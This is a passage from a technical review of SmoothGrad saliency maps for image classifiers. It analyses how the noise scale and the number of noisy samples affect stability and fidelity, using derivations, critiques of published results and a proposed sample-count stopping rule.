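For squares, the reason is a basic identity of statistics:

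$$\mathbb{E}\left[M_c(x+\varepsilon)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[M_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\left[M_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The left side is the limit of SmoothGrad-Squared. The first term on the right is the square of the ordinary SmoothGrad map, and the second is the variance of the noisy gradients, which a method called VarGrad shows on its own. If the noise stays inside one linear region, the variance is zero, so SmoothGrad-Squared gives the squared vanilla gradient. With wider noise, a pixel can score highly because its derivative varies a lot, even if the average derivative is zero.

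For the component sin(2πkx), the squared average works out as

$$2\pi^2k^2\left(1 + \cos(4\pi kx)\,e^{-8\pi^2k^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

As σ grows, this approaches 2π²k². The score of the fast component (k = 10) therefore approaches 100 times that of the slow one (k = 1), and it stays higher at every noise level. The next table shows how much of the original value remains after each kind of average for k = 10, at a point where the slope is steepest.

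| σ | Signed | Absolute | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 82 percent | 83 percent | 73 percent |
| 0.05 | 0.7 percent | 64 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 64 percent | 50 percent |

This conflicts with the formula that Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour give for squared gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f)^2\right] \propto \int \omega^2\,|\hat f(\omega)|^2\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\,d\omega$$

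In the exact result for the sine wave, the same exponential multiplies only the part that depends on x, so wide noise does not suppress the constant part. This differs from the formula, which implies that SmoothGrad-Squared is also a band-pass filter and that wide noise should suppress the fast component.

The discrepancy comes from a step in the paper's Appendix A.3. The derivation correctly starts with the squared gradient weighted by the noise density p around one image, but then equates this with the total energy, over all possible inputs, of the gradient convolved with √p. These quantities generally differ, because multiplying the gradient by √p spreads each frequency into its neighbours, whereas convolving it with √p damps the high frequencies. The resulting formula also gives the same answer for every image, because it contains only the power of each wave and not its position. The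 paper notes a related oddity, that the formula doesn't depend on where a noise-free kernel is placed, and attributes it to the choice of origin.

The appendix also assumes that the network responds linearly to a distribution of inputs. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour call this a strong assumption that depends on the noise staying close to the image. The signed formula doesn't need it, because averaging is already linear.

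Squared maps are still sensitive to σ despite the error. The paper's SmoothGrad-Squared maps for a ResNet-50 change visibly with the noise and generally get smoother as it increases. The sine wave suggests how this can happen without damping rapid variation. With no noise, the squared gradient depends on where on the wave a pixel sits, so two neighbouring pixels with equally fast waves can have very different values. With wide noise, both values tend to 2π²k². The map becomes smoother because position on the wave no longer matters, but the fast waves keep their large scores.

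There are still good reasons to square the gradients before averaging. If a pixel already has its ideal brightness and the score falls equally whether it gets lighter or darker, the signed average is zero at every σ, but the average of the squared gradients is not. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour point out that, in general, when the noise is symmetric around the image, the signed average hides any part of the score that is also symmetric around it.

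They also report that squaring improved both scores on 10,000 ImageNet images with a vision transformer, raising the insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375 and lowering the deletion score slightly, from 0.213 to 0.209. But they ranked the pixels in the signed maps by the negative of the gradient, because their formula contains a minus sign. That sign comes from splitting the Fourier transform into real and imaginary parts, and it does not reverse the gradient. Their ranking of the signed maps therefore puts the pixels whose brightening most raises the score last, which may account for some of the difference.

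### The decision-boundary hypothesis

Bykov and colleagues doubt that 10 to 20 percent noise works only by removing fluctuations. They found that noise of this size significantly lowers classification accuracy, so it must push many noisy copies across the decision boundary, where the network's preferred class changes. They suggest that SmoothGrad gets much of its useful signal from the region around this boundary, where the class probability changes most steeply.

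The blurred-score identity holds under both accounts, but they disagree about which noisy copies make the map useful. On the smoothing account, averaging helps by cancelling fluctuations between many linear regions, whether or not the predicted class changes. On the boundary account, copies near the boundary contribute something that copies deep inside the class cannot.

Bykov and colleagues tried to use the second idea directly with NoiseGrad, which leaves the image unchanged and multiplies the network's weights by random factors, moving the boundary. They tested it on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, where the digit's location is known. As the weight noise increased, the maps generally located the digit better until the network's accuracy had fallen by about 5 percent relative to chance level, and then got worse. With the noise set to produce that drop, NoiseGrad placed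 83.5 percent of the top-ranked pixels in the right area, compared with 82.6 percent for SmoothGrad and 73.2 percent for the vanilla gradient.

These results are compatible with both accounts. Random changes to the weights also move the borders of the linear regions, so NoiseGrad averages over different gradients even when the predicted class stays the same. If accuracy falls by only 5 percent, most predictions have not changed, so few of the averaged gradients can come from the far side of the decision boundary. More may come from close to it.

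A direct test would keep σ fixed, sort the noisy copies by how confidently the network still assigns them to the original class, and average the maps from equal numbers of confident and uncertain copies separately. The uncertain copies should give clearly better maps if the boundary matters, while the two groups should do about equally well if cancelling fluctuations is enough.

Comparing probability maps with logit maps also tests the boundary hypothesis. In a two-class network, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 25 times larger at the boundary, where p = 0.5, than at p = 0.99. Noisy copies near the boundary therefore dominate an average of probability gradients, but an average of logit gradients has no such weighting. If the hypothesis is right, wide noise should help much more with probabilities than with logits, which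 are the usual choice for SmoothGrad.

One could also train a network on noisy images until it stays accurate at 20 percent noise. Few noisy copies of an image would then cross the decision boundary, so if Bykov and colleagues are right, the usual noise level should lose much of its advantage. Such training might also smooth the gradients, which would make the comparison harder to interpret, but Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that Gaussian noise during training had a negligible effect on the high-frequency content of gradient maps.

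## Measured effects of the noise scale on stability and fidelity

Sarpong and Commey describe σ as trading locality against stability. Three groups have measured parts of this trade-off by varying σ. One compared maps from separately trained networks, one destroyed the image regions a map ranks highest, and one checked how well a map predicts changes in the class score. The results do not identify a single best σ, and some of the measures improve with more noise almost by construction.

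### Two bounds that move in opposite directions

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Zhuorui Ye and Farzan Farnia, AISTATS 2025) examines how much a map depends on the particular images in the training set. Someone using saliency maps to find which part of a retina scan reveals anaemia wants a map that a similar training set would also have produced, while someone debugging one network's mistake cares more about fidelity to that network.

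Ye and Farnia define the stability error as a worst case: replace one training image, retrain, and see how much the map's expected distance from the average map over all training sets can change. Their proof follows two runs of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly drawn image:

1. The runs stay identical until they draw the replaced image, which usually takes a while if the training set is large.
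2. The weights then drift apart at a limited rate. The limit depends on the step size and on β, which bounds how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change.
3. A constant converts the distance between the weights into a distance between the maps.

Smoothing matters only in step 3, where the constant for the smoothed map is proportional to 1/σ. With N training images and a step size of at most γ/t at step t, the result is

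$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} \le \frac{K}{N-1}\,\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta\gamma)}$$

where K collects everything that doesn't depend on σ or N, such as the number of training steps and the size of the weights.

The factor of 1/σ that the paper's introduction gives for the improvement is only right when βγ is close to zero. Doubling σ lowers the bound by 29 percent if βγ = 1 and by 7 percent if βγ = 9. Since β can be very large in a deep network, the guaranteed benefit may be slight.

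The fidelity error is the largest expected distance between the smoothed map and the vanilla gradient. If the gradient changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, and the noise moves an image with m input values by at most σ√m on average, then

$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, m is 150,528 and √m is about 388, which makes this bound very loose. Let P be the product of the limits on the layers' weight norms. Neither map can be longer than P, so they are never more than 2P apart, whatever σ is. If each layer's limit is at least 1, as the paper assumes elsewhere, Λ is at least P. The bound then exceeds 2P once σ passes about 0.005, which is 0.5% of the range for pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

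The proof also assumes a smooth activation function, but the ResNet-50 networks in the experiments use ReLU. Moreover, a rising upper bound doesn't show that the error rises. The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

### Networks trained on different halves of ImageNet

Ye and Farnia drew two disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, trained a ResNet-50 on each, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. This is a far bigger change than the theorem's replacement of one training image, but retraining a network many times with one image replaced each time would have taken too much computation. The different training images may not account for the whole gap between the maps, because networks that start from different random weights also produce different maps. Woerl (2023) studies this effect in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and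 Saliency Maps*.

As σ rose, the average distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily, while the distance between each smoothed map and its vanilla gradient grew. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Ye and Farnia interpret this as confirming the trade-off.

But these are raw distances, and smoothing tends to shrink gradients because derivatives of opposite sign cancel. Suppose two vanilla maps, treated as vectors, each have length 10 and are at right angles, so they don't agree at all and are 14.1 apart. If smoothing reduces both lengths to 4 without changing their directions, the distance drops to 5.7. The stability error falls by 60 percent, although the maps agree no better than before. Each smoothed map is also 6 away from its vanilla map, even though its pattern is identical.

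Multiplying the vanilla gradient by 0.4, without adding noise, would produce exactly these numbers, so the two raw curves are consistent with smoothing that only scales down the maps.

The theorem has a similar problem, because the smoothed map goes to zero along with the stability bound as σ grows. The theorem assumes that the program rescales noisy images whose length exceeds a limit, which ordinary SmoothGrad doesn't do. The rescaling keeps the class score below some maximum B, and the integration-by-parts formula then limits the length of the smoothed map to about 0.8B/σ.

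Ye and Farnia repeated the comparison with ten networks trained on ten separate parts of ImageNet, at noise levels from 0 to 30 percent. As the noise increased, the networks' maps varied less from one another and moved further from the vanilla gradient. Using ten networks makes the estimate of variation more reliable, but the distances are still raw and only one of the two is squared, so adding them wouldn't give a meaningful best σ.

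### Agreement after removing the scale

SSIM and the overlap between the 500 highest-ranked pixels are better tests because uniform dimming affects neither. Ye and Farnia calculated SSIM on maps rescaled for display, and the overlap depends only on the order of the pixels. The overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 sets divided by the number in at least one. Ye and Farnia used 512 test images, 15 percent noise and 100 samples.

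Besides the two networks trained on separate halves, they compared two published ResNet-50s with different training recipes, and networks with different architectures, including Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network. They also applied the noise to Integrated Gradients and to Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which make coarse heatmaps from a late layer. The table shows half of their 16 comparisons.

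| Networks | Method | SSIM, unsmoothed | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, unsmoothed | Overlap, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, separate halves | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50, separate halves | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| ResNet-50, separate halves | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| ResNet-50, separate halves | Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |
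| ResNet-50, two recipes | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

The overlap rose in all 16 comparisons. SSIM rose in 13, stayed the same in one and fell in two. Shrinkage can't explain these gains, so smoothing does make the patterns more alike.

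The maps still disagree a lot. An overlap of 0.061 means the maps from networks trained on separate halves shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and 0.122 means about 109. Two random sets would share about five. Ye and Farnia write that smoothing can "largely" mitigate the instability caused by different training recipes, which seems too strong for a rise in SSIM from 0.150 to 0.179.

SSIM fell for Grad-CAM on the separate halves, from 0.872 to 0.846. Ye and Farnia attribute the drop to the noise sometimes changing one network's heatmap considerably but not the other's. The starting value may be misleadingly high. They displayed Grad-CAM as colours laid over the photograph, and their SSIM settings include one for colour images. If they compared those overlays, the shared photograph would have raised the score for any pair of networks.

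The coarse grid in a ResNet-50's last layers is a simpler explanation for Grad-CAM's low overlap. These layers divide the image into 49 cells of 1,024 pixels each. The top 500 pixels cover about half a cell, so a small shift in the peak can remove most of the overlap.

For Integrated Gradients, SSIM between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T also fell, from 0.268 to 0.242, even though the overlap more than doubled. SSIM covers the whole map and the overlap only the top 1 percent of pixels, so the two networks' maps may have become more alike in their brightest pixels and less alike elsewhere. With vanilla gradients, the same pair's SSIM did not change. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that smoothing barely changed the grain of a vision transformer's maps, but the doubled overlap here shows that it can still change which pixels rank highest.

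Testing a single noise level can't show whether 15 percent is better than 5 or 25. Ye and Farnia therefore also plotted SSIM and overlap against σ for the two half-ImageNet networks. They conclude that a "proper choice of σ" works best but don't give the value. If the best value is in the middle of the range, agreement stops improving at some point while the raw distance keeps falling. Shrinkage would then be the obvious reason for the rest of the fall.

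Ye and Farnia define the noise level relative to the range of possible pixel values. However, they ran SmoothGrad with PAIR's library, which scales the noise for each input by the range of pixel values in that input. Low-contrast photographs therefore probably received less noise than the nominal 15 percent.

Agreement between networks does not prove that an explanation is correct, because an edge detector would give the same map for every network and score a perfect 1 on both measures. Studying how σ affects Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks would help rule out that kind of agreement, but Ye and Farnia leave this for future work.

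### Destroying the top-ranked regions

Goh and colleagues tested a much wider range of noise scales, from 0.0001 to 2, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two pretrained networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. Their perturbation score resembles the deletion score but uses regions of 15 × 15 pixels. They filled the 30 regions with the highest average saliency with random values, one region at a time, and tracked the class score. These regions cover about 13 percent of the image. A small area under the curve means that the network relies on the regions the map marks as salient.

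They also measured total variation at several magnifications of each map and combined the results into one number. Uniformly dimming a map changes neither measure, because the perturbation score uses only the order of the regions and the program rescales every map before computing total variation.

Converting the paper's σ into a noise level requires the input range, which the paper doesn't give. However, σ applies to normalised inputs, and the proposed search for each image's σ starts from the average absolute pixel value, an odd choice unless pixels can be negative. The networks therefore most likely received standard ImageNet-normalised inputs, with a range of 4.76. The table combines the results for 100 samples, and lower is better in every column.

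| σ | Noise level | Perturbation, DenseNet121 | Perturbation, ResNet152 | Total variation, DenseNet121 | Total variation, ResNet152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 percent | 23.45 | 23.00 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 percent | 23.60 | 23.14 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 percent | 23.90 | 23.46 | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 percent | 22.03 | 21.44 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 percent | 21.24 | 20.83 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
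| 0.5 | 10.5 percent | 21.25 | 21.00 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 0.7 | 14.7 percent | 21.39 | 21.37 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 21 percent | 21.88 | 22.16 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 42 percent | 23.54 | 24.48 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

The perturbation score is best at a σ of 0.3 to 0.5, or about 6 to 10 percent noise, which is at or below the bottom of the usual range. The two values are nearly tied for DenseNet121, while ResNet152 does slightly better at 0.3. At 21 percent noise, ResNet152 loses about 60 percent of its improvement over the smallest σ, and DenseNet121 loses about 30 percent. At 42 percent noise, ResNet152 scores worse than with almost no noise.

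Total variation mostly keeps falling until σ reaches 1. In Goh and colleagues' results, it falls between 0.3 and 0.7 for both networks at all three sample counts, although they write that it seems to increase with σ. From 6 to 21 percent noise, then, the maps get smoother while the perturbation score gets worse, so choosing σ by smoothness alone would add too much noise for this test.

This is only indirect evidence about SmoothGrad, because the sweep used SmoothTaylor, which multiplies each gradient by its noise (with the sign reversed) before averaging. For pixel i, integration by parts gives the limit for unlimited samples:

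$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\right] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 S_{c,\sigma}}{\partial x_i^2}(x)$$

SmoothTaylor therefore estimates the curvature of the blurred score, whereas SmoothGrad estimates its slope. A pixel whose brightness raises the score at a constant rate has a high value in a SmoothGrad map and zero in an ideal SmoothTaylor map. Both methods run the network on the same noisy images, so very wide noise probably harms both. However, there is no reason to expect the same σ to be best for both.

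If all 100 noisy copies stay in one linear region, as can happen at the smallest noise scales, the result is the vanilla gradient with each value multiplied by its own small random number. Averaging over 225 pixels removes much of that randomness, so the perturbation scores at the top of the table may be close to those of the vanilla gradient. Total variation doesn't benefit from this averaging, so the random factors probably inflate it.

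### Predicting changes in the score

Yeh and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on MNIST digits using uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount of up to r in either direction. They varied the radius r from 0.1 to 2.0. The standard deviation of this noise is r/√3, so if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, it ranged from about 6 to 115 percent of the pixel range.

They measured infidelity with perturbations that turn the digit into a black image with some Gaussian noise. They also measured sensitivity, the largest change in the map Φ when the image changes slightly:

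$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le\delta}\ \|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|$$

The experiment measured sensitivity as the largest change in the map over 50 random images in which no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.1. Every map was scaled to length 1 before computing sensitivity and by the best possible constant before computing infidelity, so the experiment avoids the shrinkage problem.

As the radius grew, sensitivity fell throughout, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Yeh and colleagues don't name the radius with the lowest infidelity, but they report that smoothing with a radius of 0.2, equivalent to about 12 percent noise, lowered infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. For maps of length 1, the drop in sensitivity corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from roughly 0.63 to 0.97.

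The improvement was less consistent on colour images, for which the maps were multiplied by the image and the perturbations removed square patches. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but sensitivity stayed at 1.15. On ImageNet, sensitivity roughly halved, from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

Moving away from the vanilla gradient can improve a measure of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues explain why with a function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the function is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so b appears not to matter. But raising b to 15.9 raises the function to 18. Averaging the gradient over many stripes gives about (0.5, 0.5), which implies the correct increase of 2 for a rise of 4 in b.

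They also proved a more general condition under which smoothing helps:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_{\text{smooth}}, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\right]$$

Here z is a noisy copy of the image. C₁ is small if the network responds to the perturbations in nearly the same way at every z, and C₂ is small if the map's errors at different z cancel because they have opposite signs. If the fraction is below 1, the smoothed map's infidelity is lower than the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps nearby. The paper requires C₁ to be at most 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4, so the guarantee holds in fewer cases than the theorem states.

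The condition is consistent with the shape of the infidelity curve. A little noise mainly cancels errors. Wide noise brings in images that the network responds to differently, so C₁ may grow until the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why some curves turn and others don't

| Measure | Source | As σ rises | Best noise level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw distance between networks' maps | Ye and Farnia | falls throughout | highest tested |
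| Raw distance from the vanilla gradient | Ye and Farnia | rises throughout | 0 |
| SSIM and top-500 overlap | Ye and Farnia | usually better at 15 percent than at 0 | not stated |
| Perturbation score | Goh and colleagues | improves, then worsens | 6 to 10 percent |
| Total variation | Goh and colleagues | mostly falls, then rises | about 21 percent |
| Sensitivity to the input | Yeh and colleagues | falls throughout | highest tested |
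| Infidelity | Yeh and colleagues | falls, then rises | not stated |

A useless map can do well on several of these measures. Yeh and colleagues note that a map that is the same for every image has the lowest possible sensitivity, and a blank map would also have zero total variation and zero distance between networks. More noise brings the maps somewhat closer to these useless ones, so the measures are poor at showing when σ is too large. Total variation did rise at the largest σ, but probably because of Monte Carlo error, which adds its own speckle.

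Smoothing can't improve fidelity when fidelity is measured as distance from the vanilla gradient, because that distance is already zero without noise. This is why Ye and Farnia, who use this measure, find that fidelity gets worse with noise. Their result doesn't conflict with that of Yeh and colleagues, who compare the map with what the network does and find that moderate noise improves fidelity.

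The perturbation score and infidelity both test a map against the network's output, and both are best at a moderate noise scale. They are therefore more useful guides to σ, but there is little evidence for an exact value. The only sweep that used such a test on photographs was for SmoothTaylor, and the SmoothGrad sweep used handwritten digits.

The studies also measured different kinds of stability. Yeh and colleagues changed the image, while Ye and Farnia changed the training data and note that stability to training data does not imply resistance to adversarial changes in the image. Similarly, Bhusal and Alam (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, made maps more stable when the input changed. But it could also make them change more between cases where the prediction was the same and the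 logits differed only slightly. A σ that stabilizes a map against small changes to the image may therefore do much less to stabilize it across training sets.

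## How many noisy samples are enough

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples. The Monte Carlo error remaining at that point depends on how much the gradient varies between noisy copies, so 50 samples can be plenty for one network and far too few for another. A program can measure the remaining error as it runs and stop when the map is accurate enough.

### The error in a single pixel

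Let μ be the average of a pixel's derivative over infinitely many noisy copies, and s the standard deviation of the derivative from copy to copy. The copies are independent, so the average over n of them has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples.

Reducing the standard error of a pixel's averaged gradient to a third of the true mean μ takes 9(s/μ)² samples, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient across noisy samples. A pixel with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 therefore needs 900 samples. After 50 samples, its standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the mean, and the average has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. If the standard deviation is only twice the mean, 36 samples are enough.

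Taking absolute values for display turns these random errors into brightness. After 50 samples, a pixel with a true average of 0 and a spread of 1 has an average displayed value of 0.11, while the pixel with a true average of 0.1 averages 0.14, so a viewer could hardly tell them apart. Fixing the random seed makes such a map reproducible but doesn't remove the error.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that the SmoothGrad average is unbiased and consistent, so it is right on average at any n and approaches the true value as n grows. Neither property determines how large n must be.

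A program can estimate s for every pixel by keeping a running sum of the squared derivatives as well as the derivatives. Turning the standard error into a confidence interval is riskier. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, point out that such intervals are only valid for large n, and that a few extreme values can distort a small average. If one noisy copy in 200 has an enormous gradient, a run of 50 copies will usually include none of these and underestimate s.

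### Agreement between whole maps

The same reasoning extends to a whole map, treated as a long vector. Suppose two people run SmoothGrad on the same image with different random seeds and n samples each. Their maps share the true signal, but their random errors are independent. Let k be the total noise variance divided by the squared signal:

$$k = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}$$

The expected product of the two maps is Σμᵢ², because the independent errors average out. The expected squared length of each map is Σμᵢ² + Σsᵢ²/n. With many pixels, the cosine similarity of the two maps is therefore close to

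$$r = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

Each map's similarity to the map with unlimited samples is the square root of this.

| k | Agreement at n = 50 | at n = 200 | at n = 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

With k = 50, two people who each use the usual 50 samples would get maps with a similarity of only 0.5 to each other and 0.71 to the map they are both estimating.

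These figures describe the map at full resolution. Someone who only wants to know which region matters can average neighbouring pixels, which cancels part of the error. Averaging over a 15 × 15 patch would reduce the error 15-fold if the pixels' errors were independent, but neighbouring errors are probably correlated.

### A stopping rule

Nobody knows k in advance, but splitting the samples into two groups is enough to estimate it:

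1. Put the odd-numbered gradients into one running average and the even-numbered ones into another.
2. After a first batch of, say, 50 samples, compute the cosine similarity r between the two half-averages.
3. Estimate k as (n/2)(1 − r)/r, where n is the total number of samples so far.
4. Choose a target similarity t to the unlimited-sample map and calculate the total required, n = k·t²/(1 − t²).
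5. Draw the remaining samples, check r again, and average the two halves to get the final map.

If the agreement r between two half-averages of 25 samples each is one third, then k is about 50. Reaching t = 0.95 then takes about 460 samples in total, at which point r should be about 0.82. If r is close to zero or negative after the first batch, the estimate of k is useless, and the simplest remedy is to double n and try again.

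The comparison has to use the signed derivatives, before the program takes absolute values or combines the colour channels. Two signed maps of pure Gaussian noise have a cosine similarity of about zero, but their absolute values have a similarity of 0.64 because all the entries are positive. For SmoothGrad-Squared, which discards the signs, subtracting each map's mean before comparing avoids most of this problem.

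Each sample requires one forward pass for the class score and one backward pass for its gradient. If a pair of passes takes 10 milliseconds, 50 samples take half a second per image and 800 take eight seconds. For a test set of 10,000 images, the totals are about 1.4 and 22 hours. Running many copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The stopping rule needs no extra passes, since both halves are used in the final map.

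### What the theoretical bounds guarantee

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derived a sample count that is sufficient for any network whose gradient never exceeds a length G. With Gaussian noise and d input values, the SmoothGrad map is within a distance ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

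$$n \ge C\left(\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

The paper doesn't specify the constant C, so the bound doesn't give an actual sample count. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an error of 10 percent of G and a 95 percent guarantee, the bound is about 1,500 times C.

Under the bound, the required number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of input values, so large images don't need many more samples than small ones. The noise scale σ does not appear in the bound because the bound allows gradients to vary as much as G permits, whatever σ is.

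The variance formula gives a bound without the unknown constant. The total noise variance can't exceed G², so the root-mean-square error of the map is at most G/√n, and 100 samples keep it to at most 10 percent of G. That error could still be as large as the map itself if derivatives of opposite sign cancel and leave the smoothed map only a tenth as long as the longest gradient.

Solving the 2021 bound for ε gives an error that falls as 1/√n. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, cite it in this form, as an O(m^−1/2) result, with m for the sample count. They also use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an explicit count for a single pixel whose derivative always lies in a range of width R:

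$$n = \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here t is the largest acceptable error. For a derivative between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability. If the derivative's standard deviation were 0.2, about 16 samples would be enough under a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger number because it uses only the range. For a deep network, the known bound on that range is a product of weight norms over all the layers, which is usually enormous.

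In practice, Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer samples than their theory suggests. They compared SmoothGrad with a method that fits a linear model to the scores of the noisy copies and has the same limit as the number of samples grows. The two methods' explanations converged at around 100 samples, and SmoothGrad's sensitivity to small input changes levelled off at around 200. Convergence was faster with a smaller σ and slower for a less accurate network. But their networks had 2 to 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units, so these counts are weak evidence of how many samples ImageNet classifiers need.

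### Half-averages on ImageNet networks

Binder and colleagues measured the distance between two averages made from separate sets of noisy copies, as the stopping rule does. On the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, they averaged 25, 50 or 100 maps with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 (21 percent of the range if the inputs had the usual ImageNet normalisation). They wanted to compare gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the class score back through the network, so they published ratios between the two methods' distances instead of the distances themselves.

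Those ratios contain enough information for a rough estimate of k. For maps scaled to length 1, the distance between the half-averages is

$$\sqrt{2(1-r)} = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{n+k}}$$

where n is the number of maps in each average. For ResNet-50, the median distance for gradient times input was 5.4, 6.8 and 8.0 times that of one LRP variant at 25, 50 and 100 samples. LRP's own distance should fall roughly as 1/√n, because its averages already agree closely. Under that assumption, k = 65 reproduces all three ratios. The same calculation works for the other two networks, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny.

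| Network | Estimated k | Agreement of two maps at n = 50 | Samples for 0.95 similarity to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 0.43 | about 600 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 35 | 0.59 | about 325 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 20 | 0.71 | about 185 |

The values for plain SmoothGrad will differ somewhat, because these maps multiply each gradient by the noisy image, which adds variance. Still, the estimates suggest that 50 samples leave a lot of random error when the noise is strong, and that the number of samples required can differ threefold between networks.

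Squared gradients converged more slowly in the study. Between 25 and 100 samples, the ratio to LRP stayed at about 337 for unscaled gradient times input on ResNet-50, but rose from 447 to 655 for squared gradients. If the distance for gradient times input halved, as the 1/√n rule predicts, the distance for squared gradients fell by only about a quarter. The figure is almost the same for the other two networks. Squaring exaggerates the largest gradients, so a few noisy copies can probably dominate the average. A sample count that was enough for signed maps may therefore be too small for SmoothGrad-Squared.

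### Regular and robust models from 50 to 800 samples

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how much SmoothGrad maps change with the sample count. They used two regular ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, on 1,735 validation images that all four networks classified correctly. With σ fixed at 0.15, they compared each image's 50-sample map with its maps at 100, 200, 500 and 800 samples.

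| Network | Average SSIM with the 50-sample map |
| --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 0.642 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.785 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.965 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.978 |

Regular models' maps therefore keep changing after 50 samples, while robust models' maps barely change. The paper's supplementary materials show the image with the biggest gap between the two kinds of ResNet. For that image, the SSIM was 0.363 for the regular network and 0.917 for the robust one, and the total pixel-by-pixel difference between the maps at 50 and 800 samples was more than five times as large for the regular network. Bansal and colleagues note that the regular network's maps may still look stable to the eye.

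Every comparison included the 50-sample map, whose random error lowered all the scores, so the low scores don't mean that the maps were still changing at 500 or 800 samples. With k = 50 and fresh noise for each map, even a perfect map would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to a 50-sample reference. Comparing two independent 800-sample maps would have shown directly how much error remained.

Another experiment in the paper explains why robust models need fewer samples. Bansal and colleagues added noise to each image once and compared the vanilla gradients before and after. For their example image, the SSIM between the two was 0.22 for GoogLeNet and 0.74 for its robust version. Over the whole test set, the average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for robust models. A robust model's gradient evidently changes little from one noisy copy to the next, so s is small and a few samples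 are enough. The robust networks were also less accurate on ImageNet, at 51 and 56 percent compared with 69 and 76 percent for the standard versions, so saving samples is not a good enough reason to switch to one.

### Whether the extra samples mislead

Bansal and colleagues also compared the regular ResNet's SmoothGrad maps with the robust ResNet's vanilla gradient. The two became more alike as the sample count rose. Their main example gives these SSIM values:

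| Samples | SSIM with the robust model's gradient |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (vanilla gradient) | 0.518 |
| 50 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0.706 |
| 200 | 0.712 |
| 500 | 0.737 |
| 800 | 0.738 |

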